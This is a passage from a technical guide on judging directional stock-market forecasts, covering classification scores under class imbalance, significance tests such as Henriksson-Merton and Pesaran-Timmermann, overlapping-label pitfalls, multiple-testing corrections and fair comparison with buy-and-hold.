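For Model A, the numerator is 135 × 15 − 85 × 15 = 750 and the denominator is √(220 × 30 × 150 × 100) ≈ 9,950, which gives a score of 0.075. Scores range from −1 (every call wrong) to 1 (every call right), and a forecast with no skill averages 0 at any base rate.

The always-up forecast makes no down calls, so the coefficient's numerator and denominator are both zero and it is undefined. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the zero counts in the confusion matrix with a very small number and show that the coefficient approaches 0 as that number does. Other researchers simply set the coefficient to 0. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of when to stop training a model, does this and also sets a class's F1 to 0 when its denominator is zero.

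Chicco and Jurman argue that all fields should prefer the Matthews correlation to accuracy and F1, because it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. In their clearest example, 91 patients are sick and 9 are healthy, and a classifier labels 90 of the sick patients correctly and all 9 healthy ones wrongly. Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 for the sick is 0.95, but the Matthews correlation is −0.03. In a market that rose in 91 of 100 periods, a forecaster that made one mistaken down call and otherwise always said "up" would get the same scores.

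Chicco and Jurman found a similar pattern in real data on colon cancer. K-nearest neighbours had the highest accuracy and F1 of five methods, while gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, had the highest Matthews correlation. Gradient boosting recognised 69% of the healthy people and k-nearest neighbours only 52%. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes the Matthews correlation as the standard measure for any task with two classes.

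Both examples are good arguments against accuracy and single-class F1 but weaker ones against the other scores in the table. For the 100 patients, balanced accuracy is 0.49 and macro-F1 is 0.47, so either would have shown that the classifier was poor. In the colon cancer data, balanced accuracy also puts gradient boosting ahead, by 0.77 to 0.72. Chicco and Jurman accept that macro-F1 behaves more like the Matthews correlation than single-class F1 does, but they consider macro-F1 biased and not yet standard practice.

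The main objection is that the Matthews correlation depends on the base rate. For the forecaster with Model B's recalls, it falls from 0.167 to 0.089 when the share of rising periods goes from 60% to 93%. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists this as an obstacle to comparing results across datasets. The fall is partly justified, since the down calls have become less reliable. But a Matthews correlation from a bull run is not directly comparable with one from a flat market, even for the same forecaster.

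Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, disputes the claim that a high Matthews correlation guarantees a good classifier. In his simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss could score fairly high when the reference labels, the supposedly correct answers it is checked against, contained errors. Such errors are a serious concern in medicine and satellite mapping, where experts often disagree about the right label, but less so for a stock index, whose closing prices are on record. Even so, an evaluator who forgets to adjust for dividends will mislabel some days.

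Opitz objects that extra errors can sometimes raise the Matthews correlation. This can happen with three or more classes, such as up, down and flat. With only up and down, an extra wrong call never raises it, as differentiating the formula shows. He also argues more broadly that no measure is perfect, because reducing the table to a single number loses information.

*The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, by Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), supports him with a result about averages. When two scores rank a group of classifiers differently, a good compromise should sit halfway between the two rankings. The study simulated sets of 1,000 classifiers in which the positive class made up 1% of cases, then combined pairs of scores with ordinary, geometric and harmonic averages. The combined scores often nearly reproduced one of the two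 original rankings, and the best compromise depended on which classifiers were in the group. Macro-F1 is an ordinary average of two F1 scores, so weighting them equally does not guarantee that they influence the ranking equally. This matters most over long horizons in a steeply rising market, where falls are about as rare as the positive cases in the simulation.

A more basic problem is that "macro F1" has two definitions. Some researchers average the two precisions, average the two recalls, and then take the harmonic mean of those averages. This gives Model A 0.540 instead of 0.480, although Model B scores 0.583 either way. Opitz reports that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. He also checked 42 papers describing language-processing competitions, where macro F1 was the most common measure, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula for the measure they used.

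With only two classes, the simplest safeguard is to publish both recalls, the base rate and the number of periods, because anyone can then rebuild the two-by-two table and work out every score in this section. Opitz adds that recalls carry over to new conditions better than precisions do. If the recalls hold steady in another market, the precision of a down call there is the recall for down times the share of periods that fall, divided by the share of periods called down.

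### Why models trained in a bull run call "up"

A model can have a poor F1 for down even if nothing went wrong in training. Most classifiers learn by reducing their average error over the training days. If 60% of those days are up and the inputs are little help in predicting tomorrow, a model gets the lowest error by putting the chance of a rise close to 60% every day. Its forecasts might range from 55% to 65%, and with the usual threshold of 50%, every one becomes an up call. Chicco and Jurman cite research showing that several types of classifier favour the larger class in this way.

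The model's probabilities may be calibrated. For example, the market may rise on 55% of the days to which the model gives a 55% chance of a rise. As with the volatility forecasts described earlier, reducing the probabilities to "up" or "down" discards the difference between days with a higher chance of a rise and days with a lower one.

One remedy is to weight the classes during training. With 150 up days and 100 down days, a developer can count each error on a down day 1.5 times, which gives both classes equal total weight. For a model that outputs probabilities, this divides the odds of a rise (the chance of a rise divided by the chance of a fall) by 1.5. A day with a 60% chance of a rise has odds of 1.5, which become 1, or 50%. A day with a 56% chance ends up at 46%, so the model calls "down".

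The developer can get almost the same result by raising the threshold from 50% to 60% without changing the training. In theory the two methods are equivalent, but real models can do better with both. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested several methods on artificial data with a very rare positive class. Without threshold adjustment, the best F1 was 58.0%, from a classifier with class weights. Adjusting the threshold as well raised that classifier's F1 to the highest possible on the data.

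A third remedy is to change the training data, usually by discarding examples of the common class. In *Predicting Stock Price Movement as an Image Classification Problem*, Steinbacher (2023) trained a model on charts of the first hour of trading in large NASDAQ stocks to predict whether the price would then rise at least 2% by the close, fall at least 2%, or do neither. Steinbacher removed training examples at random until the three classes were nearly equal. In the test data, 73% of cases were "neither".

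The model predicted 1,108 large rises when there were 566, and 555 large falls when there were 299. Only 20% of its fall calls were right, but that is about twice the 9% share of large falls in the test data, so the calls did contain information. The model's overall accuracy was 51.5%, while always answering "neither" would have scored 72.8%. Foody warns that creating artificial examples of the rare class can add bias and make the model fit the few real examples too closely.

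All these remedies produce more down calls without adding information about the market. The day with a 56% chance of a rise gets a down call that is more likely to be wrong than right, and a model that makes many such calls will be less accurate than one that always predicts up.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold for calling "up" depends on which score the developer wants to maximise. It is 50% for accuracy and the base rate of up days, p, for balanced accuracy. On a day with a chance s of a rise, calling "up" instead of "down" adds s/(pN) to the expected recall for up and takes (1 − s)/((1 − p)N) from the expected recall for down, where N is the number of days. The gain is larger than the loss only when s is above p.

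*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50%. The paper also proves that a model with no information, which gives every case the same probability, gets its highest expected F1 by calling every case positive.

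The table applies these rules to a model that gives every day in the example year a 60% chance of a rise.

| Score to maximise | Call "up" when the chance of a rise is at least | Result for the uninformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | Up every day, accuracy 60% |
| F1 for up | 37.5% | Up every day, F1 0.75 |
| F1 for down | about 71% | Down every day, F1 0.57 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | Any mix of calls scores 0.5 |

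Tuning a model for F1 on up calls is a poor choice in a bull run. The tuned model would call "up" even on a day with only a 40% chance of a rise. It will call "up" almost all the time and get a high F1 without necessarily having learned anything.

Macro-F1 causes the opposite problem. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to label biomedical articles by subject, with 26,853 possible labels, and chose a separate threshold for each label to maximise macro-F1. The model had no useful information about some rare labels, and the best thresholds for those were so low that it attached labels such as "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles. The equivalent in an up-or-down forecast is a model that makes as many down calls as there are falls but places them at random.

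A threshold can also look best on the tuning data by chance. Lipton and colleagues show that F1 is especially prone to this when the positive class is rare. Suppose a developer tunes an uninformed model for F1 on down calls in a market that falls in 7% of periods. The right threshold calls "down" every time. But there is a 7% chance that the market really fell in the period where the model predicted the highest chance of a fall. If it did, and the data covers fewer than about 190 periods, a threshold that calls "down" only in that period will score higher. At a half-year horizon, 190 separate periods would take 95 years.

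## Testing whether the result could be luck

A forecaster can have a good year by guessing. Model A got 15 of its 30 down calls right, three more than expected from random guessing. Model B got 50 of its 100 right, ten more than expected. A significance test calculates the p-value, the probability that a forecaster with no skill would do at least as well. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 5% as evidence that luck is not the whole explanation.

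### When a directional forecast has value

Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I*, showed that whether an up-or-down forecast has value to an investor depends on its recall for down periods, p₁, and its recall for up periods, p₂. The forecast has no value if p₁ + p₂ = 1 and positive value if the sum is above 1.

The reason is easier to see in odds. In the example year, the odds of a rise are 150 to 100, or 1.5. An up call multiplies those odds by p₂ / (1 − p₁), the share of rises the forecaster calls "up" divided by the share of falls it calls "up". When the recalls add up to 1, this ratio is 1 and the call doesn't change the odds. Model B has recalls of 1/2 for down and 2/3 for up, so its up calls multiply the odds by 1.33, from 1.5 to 2, which is a 67% chance of a rise.

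A sum below 1 is also informative. A forecaster who is always wrong has a sum of 0, and an investor who did the opposite would always be right. Henriksson and Merton doubt that such forecasters exist, because anyone skilled enough to be reliably wrong would notice and reverse the calls. They therefore recommend a one-tailed test, in which only an unusually good record counts as evidence of skill.

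Henriksson and Merton call the always-up forecast the stopped clock. Its sum is exactly 1 in any market, although its accuracy can be far above one half. They conclude that accuracy above one half is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for a forecast to have value, and the stopped clock shows why it is not sufficient.

A forecaster can be less accurate than a coin and still provide some information about the market's direction. Suppose that in the example year it calls 95 of the 100 falls correctly but only 24 of the 150 rises. Its accuracy is 119/250, or 47.6%. But the market rose after 24 of its 29 up calls (83%), compared with 60% of all days, and its recall sum is 1.11.

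### The count test

Nobody can observe a forecaster's true recalls, only the ones in the record. Henriksson and Merton turned the criterion into a test that needs nothing but counts. Suppose the test has N periods, of which N₁ were falls, and the forecaster made n down calls. If the calls have nothing to do with the market, the forecaster might as well have drawn n periods at random from a hat. The number of those that turn out to be falls, n₁, then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

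P(n₁ = x) = C(N₁, x) × C(N − N₁, n − x) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The average of n₁ is nN₁/N, and its variance is

nN₁(N − N₁)(N − n) / (N²(N − 1))

The z-score is the difference between the actual and average numbers of correct down calls, divided by the standard deviation. The values in the table's last column come from the exact distribution, except Model B's, which is a close approximation.

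| | Down calls | Right | Expected by luck | Standard deviation | z | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 15 | 12 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 16% |
| Model B | 100 | 50 | 40 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.6% |

A random forecaster would have about a one-in-six chance of matching Model A's record, so the model's three extra correct calls are weak evidence of skill. Model A would have needed 17 correct calls out of 30 to bring that chance below 5%, and 19 to bring it below 1%. Luck is a poor explanation for Model B's record, provided that each day's outcome is independent of the next and nobody picked Model B from among many models.

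For large samples, a normal distribution with the same average and variance is close enough to the exact one. Henriksson and Merton found this approximation excellent with as few as 50 observations when about half the periods are falls and half the calls are down. It gets worse as the split becomes lopsided, as is usual in a bull run, but the exact calculation is then short because few combinations are possible.

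A binomial test compares the number of right calls with the number expected at a fixed success rate, so the result depends on the rate chosen. At a rate of 50%, 150 right calls out of 250 have a p-value of about 0.1%. Model A, Model B and the always-up forecast all get this p-value, so even a forecast that never changes appears to have skill. Henriksson and Merton accept the 50% version only where there is strong reason to believe the forecaster is equally good at predicting rising and falling periods. At the majority rate of 60%, 150 is exactly the expected number. The p-value is then about 53% for all three, and the test fails to detect the information in Model B's forecasts.

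McNemar's test, which Cheung uses, is better for testing whether a model beats the always-up forecast. It drops every period on which two forecasters agree and tests whether one of them is right on more than half of the rest. A model disagrees with the always-up forecast only when it predicts "down", and Models A and B were right on exactly half of those predictions. The test therefore finds no advantage for either model, and a larger sample at the same rates would not change that.

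### The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, start from accuracy instead of recall and arrive at almost the same test. They compare the share of right calls with the share that a matched coin would get, meaning a random forecaster that calls "up" equally often. Write T for the number of periods, ȳ for the share of periods that rose, x̄ for the share of up calls, and P for the accuracy. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, give the statistic as

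PT = (P − P\*) / √(V(P) − V(P\*))

where

P\* = ȳx̄ + (1 − ȳ)(1 − x̄)

V(P) = P\*(1 − P\*) / T

V(P\*) = [(2ȳ − 1)² x̄(1 − x̄) + (2x̄ − 1)² ȳ(1 − ȳ)] / T + 4ȳx̄(1 − ȳ)(1 − x̄) / T²

P\* is the matched coin's accuracy, calculated with the formula for a no-skill forecast. The denominator subtracts V(P\*) because ȳ and x̄ come from the same sample as P, so part of the chance variation in accuracy also appears in P\* and cancels out. If the predictor has no skill, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values above 1.645 are significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test.

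For Model A, accuracy is 0.600, P\* is 0.576 and the denominator is 0.0201, so PT is 1.19. For Model B, P\* is 0.520 and the denominator is 0.0303, so PT is 2.64. Both values are close to the z-scores from the count test. Pesaran and Timmermann also show that PT is approximately √T times the correlation between calls and outcomes (the Matthews correlation).

PT is undefined for the always-up forecast. With x̄ = 1, P\* equals ȳ, which is also the forecast's accuracy, so the numerator is zero. V(P) and V(P\*) both equal ȳ(1 − ȳ)/T, so the denominator is zero too. The test in effect compares how often the market rose after up calls and after down calls, and the always-up forecast has no down calls. PT is also undefined if the market rose in every period of the test. If a model made only one or two down calls, PT is defined, but the normal approximation is unreliable and the exact count test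 is better.

### Weighting the calls by returns

PT treats every fall alike, whatever its size. Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, built a companion test out of returns. Anatolyev, in *Nonparametric Retrospection and Monitoring of Predictability of Financial Returns*, sets out the formula. Let s be +1 for an up call and −1 for a down call, and let r be the market's return in that period. The test begins with the difference

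D = mean(s × r) − mean(s) × mean(r)

The first term is the average return of a trader who buys on each up call and bets on a fall on each down call. The second is the average return from constantly holding the trader's average position. Dividing D by √(V/T) gives a statistic that is roughly standard normal when returns are unpredictable, where, with m as the mean of s,

V = (1 − m²) × var(r) − 2m × cov(s, r²)

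Model A shows how much the sizes can matter. Suppose every rise in the example year is 0.8%. The 15 falls that Model A called correctly can vary in size, with the other 85 adjusted to keep the average fall at 0.7%.

| Size of the 15 falls called | Size of the other 85 | D per day | Return-weighted statistic | PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.47% | 0.192% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.7% | 0.70% | 0.036% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
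| 0.2% | 0.79% | −0.024% | −1.0 | 1.2 |

Model A called the worst days of the year in the top row and the mildest in the bottom row, yet PT is the same throughout. The drawback is that a few days can decide the result. The 3.3 depends on 15 large falls, and if they all came from one crash, it would be evidence about only one event.

The two tests also detect different patterns. In Anatolyev's simulations, where each return partly predicted the next, the return-weighted test detected the pattern more often than the directional one. But the volatility effect that Christoffersen and Diebold describe makes direction predictable while the expected return stays constant. The return-weighted test is unsuited to that case because it is designed to detect changes in the expected return.

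*A Simple Out-of-Sample Test of Predictability against the Random Walk Benchmark* objects that Anatolyev and Gerko's derivation assumes independence, an assumption financial data rarely satisfy. It proposes a simpler version that did better in the paper's own simulations. However, this version tests the assumption that the price has no drift in either direction. A bull run violates that assumption whether or not the forecaster has any skill, so rejecting it may show only that the market was rising.

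### How many falls a test needs

A test's power is the chance that it detects skill that really exists. In the count test, power depends on how precisely the recalls can be estimated. If the calls are unrelated to the market, the standard error of the recall sum is approximately

√(q(1 − q) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂))

where q is the share of up calls, N₁ the number of falls and N₂ the number of rises. With 10 falls and 90 rises, the two fractions are 0.100 and 0.011. Another 90 rises would reduce their total by only 5%, while another 10 falls would reduce it by 45%. In a bull run, then, the power of the test depends mostly on the number of falls.

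The next table applies this to the steep bull run described earlier, with a 25% yearly return and 12% volatility. It shows roughly how long a record is needed for an 80% chance of detecting the skill of a forecaster with Model B's recalls, assuming independent periods and a one-tailed test at 5%.

| Horizon | Share of periods that rise | Periods needed | Falls among them | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
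| One day | 55% | 220 | 100 | 0.9 |
| One month | 73% | 270 | 70 | 22 |
| Half a year | 93% | 770 | 54 | 385 |
| One year | 98% | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |

The test needs between 50 and 100 market falls however often the predictor makes forecasts. Collecting that many takes less than a year with the most frequent forecasts but up to 2,500 years with yearly ones, so a yearly forecaster cannot prove any skill within a single bull run.

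Model B also has far more daily skill than most real forecasters could hope for. In an ordinary market that rises on 52% of days, a forecaster that calls 52% of rises and 52% of falls correctly needs about 15 years of daily calls for the same 80% chance. At 51%, it needs about 62 years. In simulations of managers who switch between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills, the common tests take longer than a human lifetime to detect timing that adds about 2% a year. To show significant skill within four years, a manager would have to beat the index by at least 1% a month.

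An insignificant result in a short test is not evidence that a model lacks skill. At its present rates, Model A would need a little over four years of testing to have an 80% chance of passing, so a one-year test was unlikely to be enough.

### When outcomes overlap

Sürek and Lau (2025), in *A refined methodological approach*, counted dividends, used a year-long horizon, and compared accuracy with the majority rate instead of 50%, steps that earlier studies often neglect. They trained XGBoost on monthly market and economic indicators from November 1987 to February 2022 to predict whether the S&P 500 would lose money over the following 12 months. A version that predicted a loss only when the estimated probability of one was above 70% was right in 55 of 60 test months, or 91.7%. The index rose over the following 12 months in 50 of those 60 cases, so always predicting a gain would have scored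 83.3%. The model predicted five losses, all correctly, and missed the other five.

The p-value depends on the question being tested. Sürek and Lau used a binomial test against the majority rate, and their counts are enough to calculate the other two p-values.

| Test | What it compares | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial | Total accuracy with 83.3% | 5.1% |
| McNemar, one-tailed | The model with always-up, where they disagree | 3.1% |
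| Henriksson-Merton count test | Down calls with random down calls | 0.005% |

If each call were a coin flip, the chance of getting all five right would be 1 in 32. Five months picked at random from 60 would all be losing months only about once in 22,000 tries, so a test that counts correct calls makes the model look extraordinary.

All three figures are calculated as if the 60 test months were independent. But each month's label covers the next 12 months, so the labels for the end of May 2008 and the end of June 2008 share 11 months of returns. Sürek and Lau also assigned months to the training, validation and test sets at random, with 70% going to training. For a typical test month, there is about a 91% chance that at least one adjacent month was in the training data.

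The model therefore didn't need to forecast. Its inputs include the ten-year Treasury yield and the price of a bond fund, which often change little from one month to the next. A decision tree can use these values to match a test month to neighbouring months in the training sample and repeat their outcome. An investor in June 2008 could not have done this, because nobody yet knew how the 12 months from May 2008 would end. Sürek and Lau argue that testing on data outside the training sample reduces concern about overfitting, but in this design the test months are only partly outside it.

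Overlapping 12-month windows also shrink the effective sample. Thirty-four years of data contain about 34 separate 12-month outcomes, even if the dataset has a row for every month. Losses also cluster, because any 12-month window that includes most of a crash is likely to end in a loss, so the ten losses in the test set probably came from only a few market declines.

Sürek and Lau also report four versions of the result, from two XGBoost models each with a 50% and a 70% threshold. The p-value was 10.8% at the lower threshold and 5.1% at the higher one, and they describe the 5.1% as significant. They read the 10.8% as the probability that the model has no information, but a p-value is the chance of a record at least this good if the model has none. The logistic regression they compare with XGBoost was tested on its own random set of 80 months, so part of the gap between the two methods may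 come from the different months.

Overlap can make trading results look better than they are in the same way. *Technical analysis with machine learning classification algorithms* (Chu, 2023) counts how often a strategy beat buy-and-hold in 1,718 trading sessions of 100 days. The strategy made just over 1,800 daily forecasts, so the sessions must overlap almost completely, and the data contain only about 18 separate ones. The best versions won slightly more than half of the sessions when trading costs were low. That is like winning 9 or 10 of 18 separate sessions, which is about what chance would produce.

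### Gaps, blocks and corrected standard errors

The direct way to keep training and test data from sharing outcomes is to train on early data, test on later data, and leave a gap at least as long as the forecast horizon. With 12-month labels, a training set that ends in December 2009 contains outcomes up to December 2010, so testing should start no earlier than the end of 2010.

A fair version of the Sürek and Lau test would have very little power. From 2011 to 2021, the S&P 500 lost money in only one calendar year, 2018, once dividends are included. A perfect forecaster would have predicted a loss only for that year. Someone picking one year at random would have a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of making the same prediction, so even a perfect forecaster would not have passed the test at the 5% level.

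Cheung ran into this limit using non-overlapping test windows and training only on earlier data. At the 128-day horizon, the fine-tuned model and the always-up forecast disagreed on only 5, 5 and 20 windows in the three S&P 500 test periods, and on 3, 10 and 10 for NASDAQ-100 stocks. Five disagreements are too few for significance at 5% in a two-tailed McNemar test, because even if the model is right on all five, the p-value is 6.25%. Cheung does not claim significance at that horizon.

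Even with clean splits, a test can mislead if outcomes come in streaks. Suppose the market and Model B could change direction only once every ten days, so that the example year consisted of 25 blocks of identical days. Model B would have called 5 of the 10 falling blocks correctly, compared with 4 expected by luck. Its z-score would drop from 2.6 to 0.8, and about one random forecaster in three would do as well. In simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann found that tests ignoring this dependence between days reject the no-skill hypothesis far too often when outcomes are highly persistent.

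Their remedy starts by rewriting the test as a regression. The evaluator codes each rise and each up call as 1 and the rest as 0, then regresses outcomes on calls. The slope is the share of rises after up calls minus the share after down calls, which is 0.114 for Model A and 0.167 for Model B. Its t-ratio is nearly identical to PT. The evaluator can then use a standard error that allows for dependence. The Newey-West method adds the correlations between errors up to h periods apart, with less weight on those further apart. For 12-month labels recorded monthly, h should be at least 11, because labels up to 11 months apart overlap. A second version adds past outcomes and past calls to the regression. In the simulations it rejected at about the right rate unless there were many forecast categories relative to the sample size.

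The block bootstrap reaches the same goal by resampling. The evaluator

1. cuts the test into blocks of consecutive periods, each longer than the overlap or the typical streak, and keeps every call together with its outcome
2. draws blocks at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original
3. recomputes the score, such as the recall sum or the accuracy gain over always-up
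4. repeats this a thousand times or more and uses the spread of the scores as the margin of error.

In a test on many stocks, each block should include all the stocks for the same dates, because stocks tend to move together. Cheung's bootstrap intervals for the model's gain over the always-up forecast included zero at every horizon. If the record contains one crash, some resampled series will have no crash and others will repeat it two or three times, but none will show how the model would handle a different crash.

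### Correcting for the models that failed

Model B's p-value of 0.6% is valid only if the model was chosen before anyone saw the results. A developer who tries 20 useless models has a 64% chance that at least one passes a 5% test, and with 100 models the chance is over 99%. Chu calls this data snooping, where someone picks a trading rule in hindsight and its success may not repeat. Each change to the threshold, horizon, start date or input variables counts as another try.

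The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tries. If Model B were the best of ten, it would need a p-value below 0.5%, and it would just miss. The correction is safe but often too strict, because ten versions of one model usually make nearly the same calls and so amount to far fewer than ten independent tries.

The Reality Check, which the economist Halbert White published in 2000, accounts for the similarity between the models. The evaluator records each model's gain over the benchmark in every period and finds the best average gain. A block bootstrap then draws the same dates for all the models, so similar models stay similar. In each resampled series, the evaluator subtracts each model's original average gain from its resampled average, to simulate models with no real advantage, and again finds the best result. The p-value is the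 share of resampled series in which this best result is at least as large as the original best average gain.

The Reality Check becomes too likely to miss a model that beats the benchmark when the list includes many terrible ones. Peter Hansen's later test for superior predictive ability reduces the influence of models that did clearly worse than the benchmark. Chu extends the Reality Check to compare whole trading methods, and reports how such corrections affected earlier findings. Sullivan, Timmermann and White found in 1999 that common technical trading rules did not beat a benchmark once they accounted for data snooping. In 2012, Bajgrowicz and Scaillet controlled the false discovery rate instead, and found none of the rules from earlier studies significant.

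The false discovery rate is the expected share of flukes among the results declared significant. Cheung controls it with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 5% × k/m. All results up to the last p-value below its limit count as significant. After this correction, fine-tuning significantly reduced the size of the model's price errors in 12 of 21 comparisons on S&P 500 stocks left out of training. But these comparisons were with the same model without fine-tuning, which is a weak baseline, so they are no evidence that the model can beat buy-and-hold.

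Repeatedly testing a growing record is another way of having many tries. Anatolyev derives thresholds for someone who recalculates a predictability test after every new period, with early results scaled down because they come from short stretches. The largest scaled value must exceed 1.96, instead of 1.645, for one-tailed significance at 5%, and 2.576 at 1%. Model B's 2.6 at the end of the year exceeds both. If the evaluator keeps monitoring new data with no fixed end, the threshold keeps rising, and the ordinary statistic must reach about 3.9 by the time the record is four times as long as when monitoring began.

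All of these corrections need a complete list of what the developer tried, which published results seldom include. A researcher can avoid the problem by committing to a single test in advance. Cheung registered one main comparison before running it. It compared separate models for each industry with one model for all stocks, at 128 days, on S&P 500 stocks that were not in the training data for either. The industry models had larger forecast errors in all three test periods, and the difference was significant in two.

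## Comparing the trading result with buy-and-hold

Luck is a poor explanation for Model B's record, but an investor who traded on its calls could still have earned less than one who bought and held. A backtest, which simulates the trades on past prices, can show whether that happened. The details of the simulation can affect the result more than the forecasts do, so an evaluator should choose them before looking at any returns.

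### Rules for a fair simulation

A simulated trade has to use a price still available after the forecast is made. A forecast that uses today's closing price comes too late to buy at that price. *SHARP* (2026), a trading system built on a language model, buys at the next morning's opening price and measures the return from that opening to the following one.

Under this rule, a trader can lose money on a correct forecast. Suppose a fund closes at 100, opens the next day at 101 and closes at 100.5. A forecast that the fund would rise that day was correct, but someone who bought at the opening lost about 0.5%. For the same reason, nobody trading on Chen's forecasts could have earned the overnight gains that count towards the forecasts' measured accuracy.

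Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how the timing of trades affected a simple rule's returns on 2026 data. The rule bought a stock for one day after a headline about strong results and sold it short (a bet that the price will fall) after a headline about weak ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the simulation traded at the close on the headline's date, but many of those headlines had come out after the close. When the simulation used publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

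The same kind of error also appears in academic journals. *Market timing with moving averages* (Glabadanidis, 2015) reported that a moving-average rule earned 3–7% a year after costs and an adjustment for risk. *Revisiting the Profitability of Market Timing with Moving Averages* (Zakamulin, 2018) traced this result to look-ahead bias, meaning that the simulated trader used information before it would have been available. Without the bias, the rule was at best marginally better than buy-and-hold, and the difference was not statistically significant.

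Returns should include dividends and interest on cash. Suppose a fund pays dividends of 1.5% a year and cash earns 4%. Leaving out dividends lowers the buy-and-hold return by 1.5 points, but lowers the return of a strategy that holds the fund on 60% of days by only about 0.9 points. Leaving out interest lowers the strategy's return by 1.6 points and doesn't affect buy-and-hold. Wang uses prices that include dividends and credits idle cash with the return of a Treasury-bill fund. *BacktestBench* (2026), which tests how well language models carry out backtests, credits no return on days without a position and charges no trading costs. Those rules suit its purpose because they give every question a single correct answer, but they are a poor model for judging a trading strategy.

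Assumptions about trading costs differ widely. SHARP assumes a cost of 0.05% for each new position, while *F²Agent* (2026), another trading system, assumes 0.3% per trade. Wang deducts 0.05%, plus a tenth of the price gap between the close and the next opening, plus an amount that grows with the order's size relative to the stock's trading volume.

The buy-and-hold result should come from the same simulation as the trading result, cover the same dates, and include the cost of the first purchase. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tests twelve trading policies on artificial prices under several assumptions about how orders fill. In the harshest setting, buy-and-hold earned 2.5 points less on average if it started in cash than if it already held its portfolio. The test had only 12 trading steps, so one purchase made a large difference. Some active policies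 seemed to handle costs better than buy-and-hold partly because buy-and-hold had to build its whole position at the start.

The policies' ranking also depended on how the simulation filled orders. In volatile markets, when Xue replaced near-perfect fills with more realistic ones, a momentum rule dropped from third place to ninth and a policy based on a DeepSeek model rose from ninth to second. Xue ranked them by Sharpe ratio, which is very uncertain when calculated from 12 returns. The ranking by total return changed much less. An evaluator with a short test should therefore report total return beside the Sharpe ratio and repeat the simulation with different fill assumptions.

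The buy-and-hold portfolio also has to contain the assets the model could choose from. Wang's agents picked from 56 large American companies, selected because they are large today. An equally weighted portfolio of all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. An agent that picked at random from the list would probably have beaten the index fund easily.

The evaluator has to decide whether a down call means moving to cash, as it does for F²Agent, or selling short. Brou and Luger also switch in and out of stocks. One of the forecasts they test is the average of past returns, which was always positive, so trading on it was identical to buy-and-hold.

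### The example year in returns

For the example year, suppose that each model holds cash when it predicts a fall, that cash earns nothing and that trading is free. Suppose also that on the days each model holds stocks, rises and falls are of average size, 0.8% and 0.7% respectively. Adding the daily returns without compounding keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Gain on up days held | Loss on down days held | Return for the year |
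|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 150 × 0.8% = 120% | 100 × 0.7% = 70% | +50% |
| Model A | 135 × 0.8% = 108% | 85 × 0.7% = 59.5% | +48.5% |
| Model B | 100 × 0.8% = 80% | 50 × 0.7% = 35% | +45% |

Both models return less than buy-and-hold, and Model B, which passed the significance tests, falls further behind. With compounding, the returns are about 64% for buy-and-hold, 61% for Model A and 56% for Model B.

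The gap comes entirely from the days with a down call, because the models hold the same position as buy-and-hold on all other days. Model B's 50 right down calls avoided losses of 35%, but its 50 wrong ones missed gains of 40%, leaving it 5 points behind. Model A avoided 10.5% and missed 12%. If a down call meant selling short, each of these days would count twice, once for the lost position and once for the opposite bet. Model A would then end the year at +47% and Model B at +40%, before any fees for borrowing shares.

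Model B earned its 45% while invested on only 60% of days, so it would look better in a comparison at equal exposure. Buy-and-hold still had a higher return than either model.

### How often a down call has to be right

Write u for the average rise, v for the average fall, c for the number of wrong down calls and d for the number of right ones. Moving to cash beats holding if the losses avoided are larger than the gains missed:

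d × v > c × u

Dividing both sides by the number of down calls and rearranging gives the condition in terms of precision:

precision for down > u / (u + v)

In the example year the threshold is 0.8 / 1.5, or 53%. Both models fall short of it, with a precision of 50%. Ignoring borrowing fees, the threshold is the same for a strategy that sells short, because selling short doubles both the losses avoided and the gains missed.

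An investor can also use the threshold to decide when to act on a forecast probability. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version for any decision in which one kind of error is worse than the other. In the example year, the investor should sell only if the chance of a fall is above 53%, that is, if the chance of a rise is below 47%. An investor who followed a model that predicts a fall whenever the chance of a rise is below 50% would sell too often, and one who followed a model tuned for balanced accuracy, with a threshold of 60%, would sell far too often.

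The formula assumes that the market's moves on days with a down call are of average size. Even if they aren't, a long-or-cash strategy beats buy-and-hold only if the market's average return on those days is lower than the return on cash. In the earlier example, Model A's 15 correct down calls came on falls of 2.0% in one version of the year and 0.2% in another. Its precision was 50% in both, but it would have ended the first at +68% and the second at +41%.

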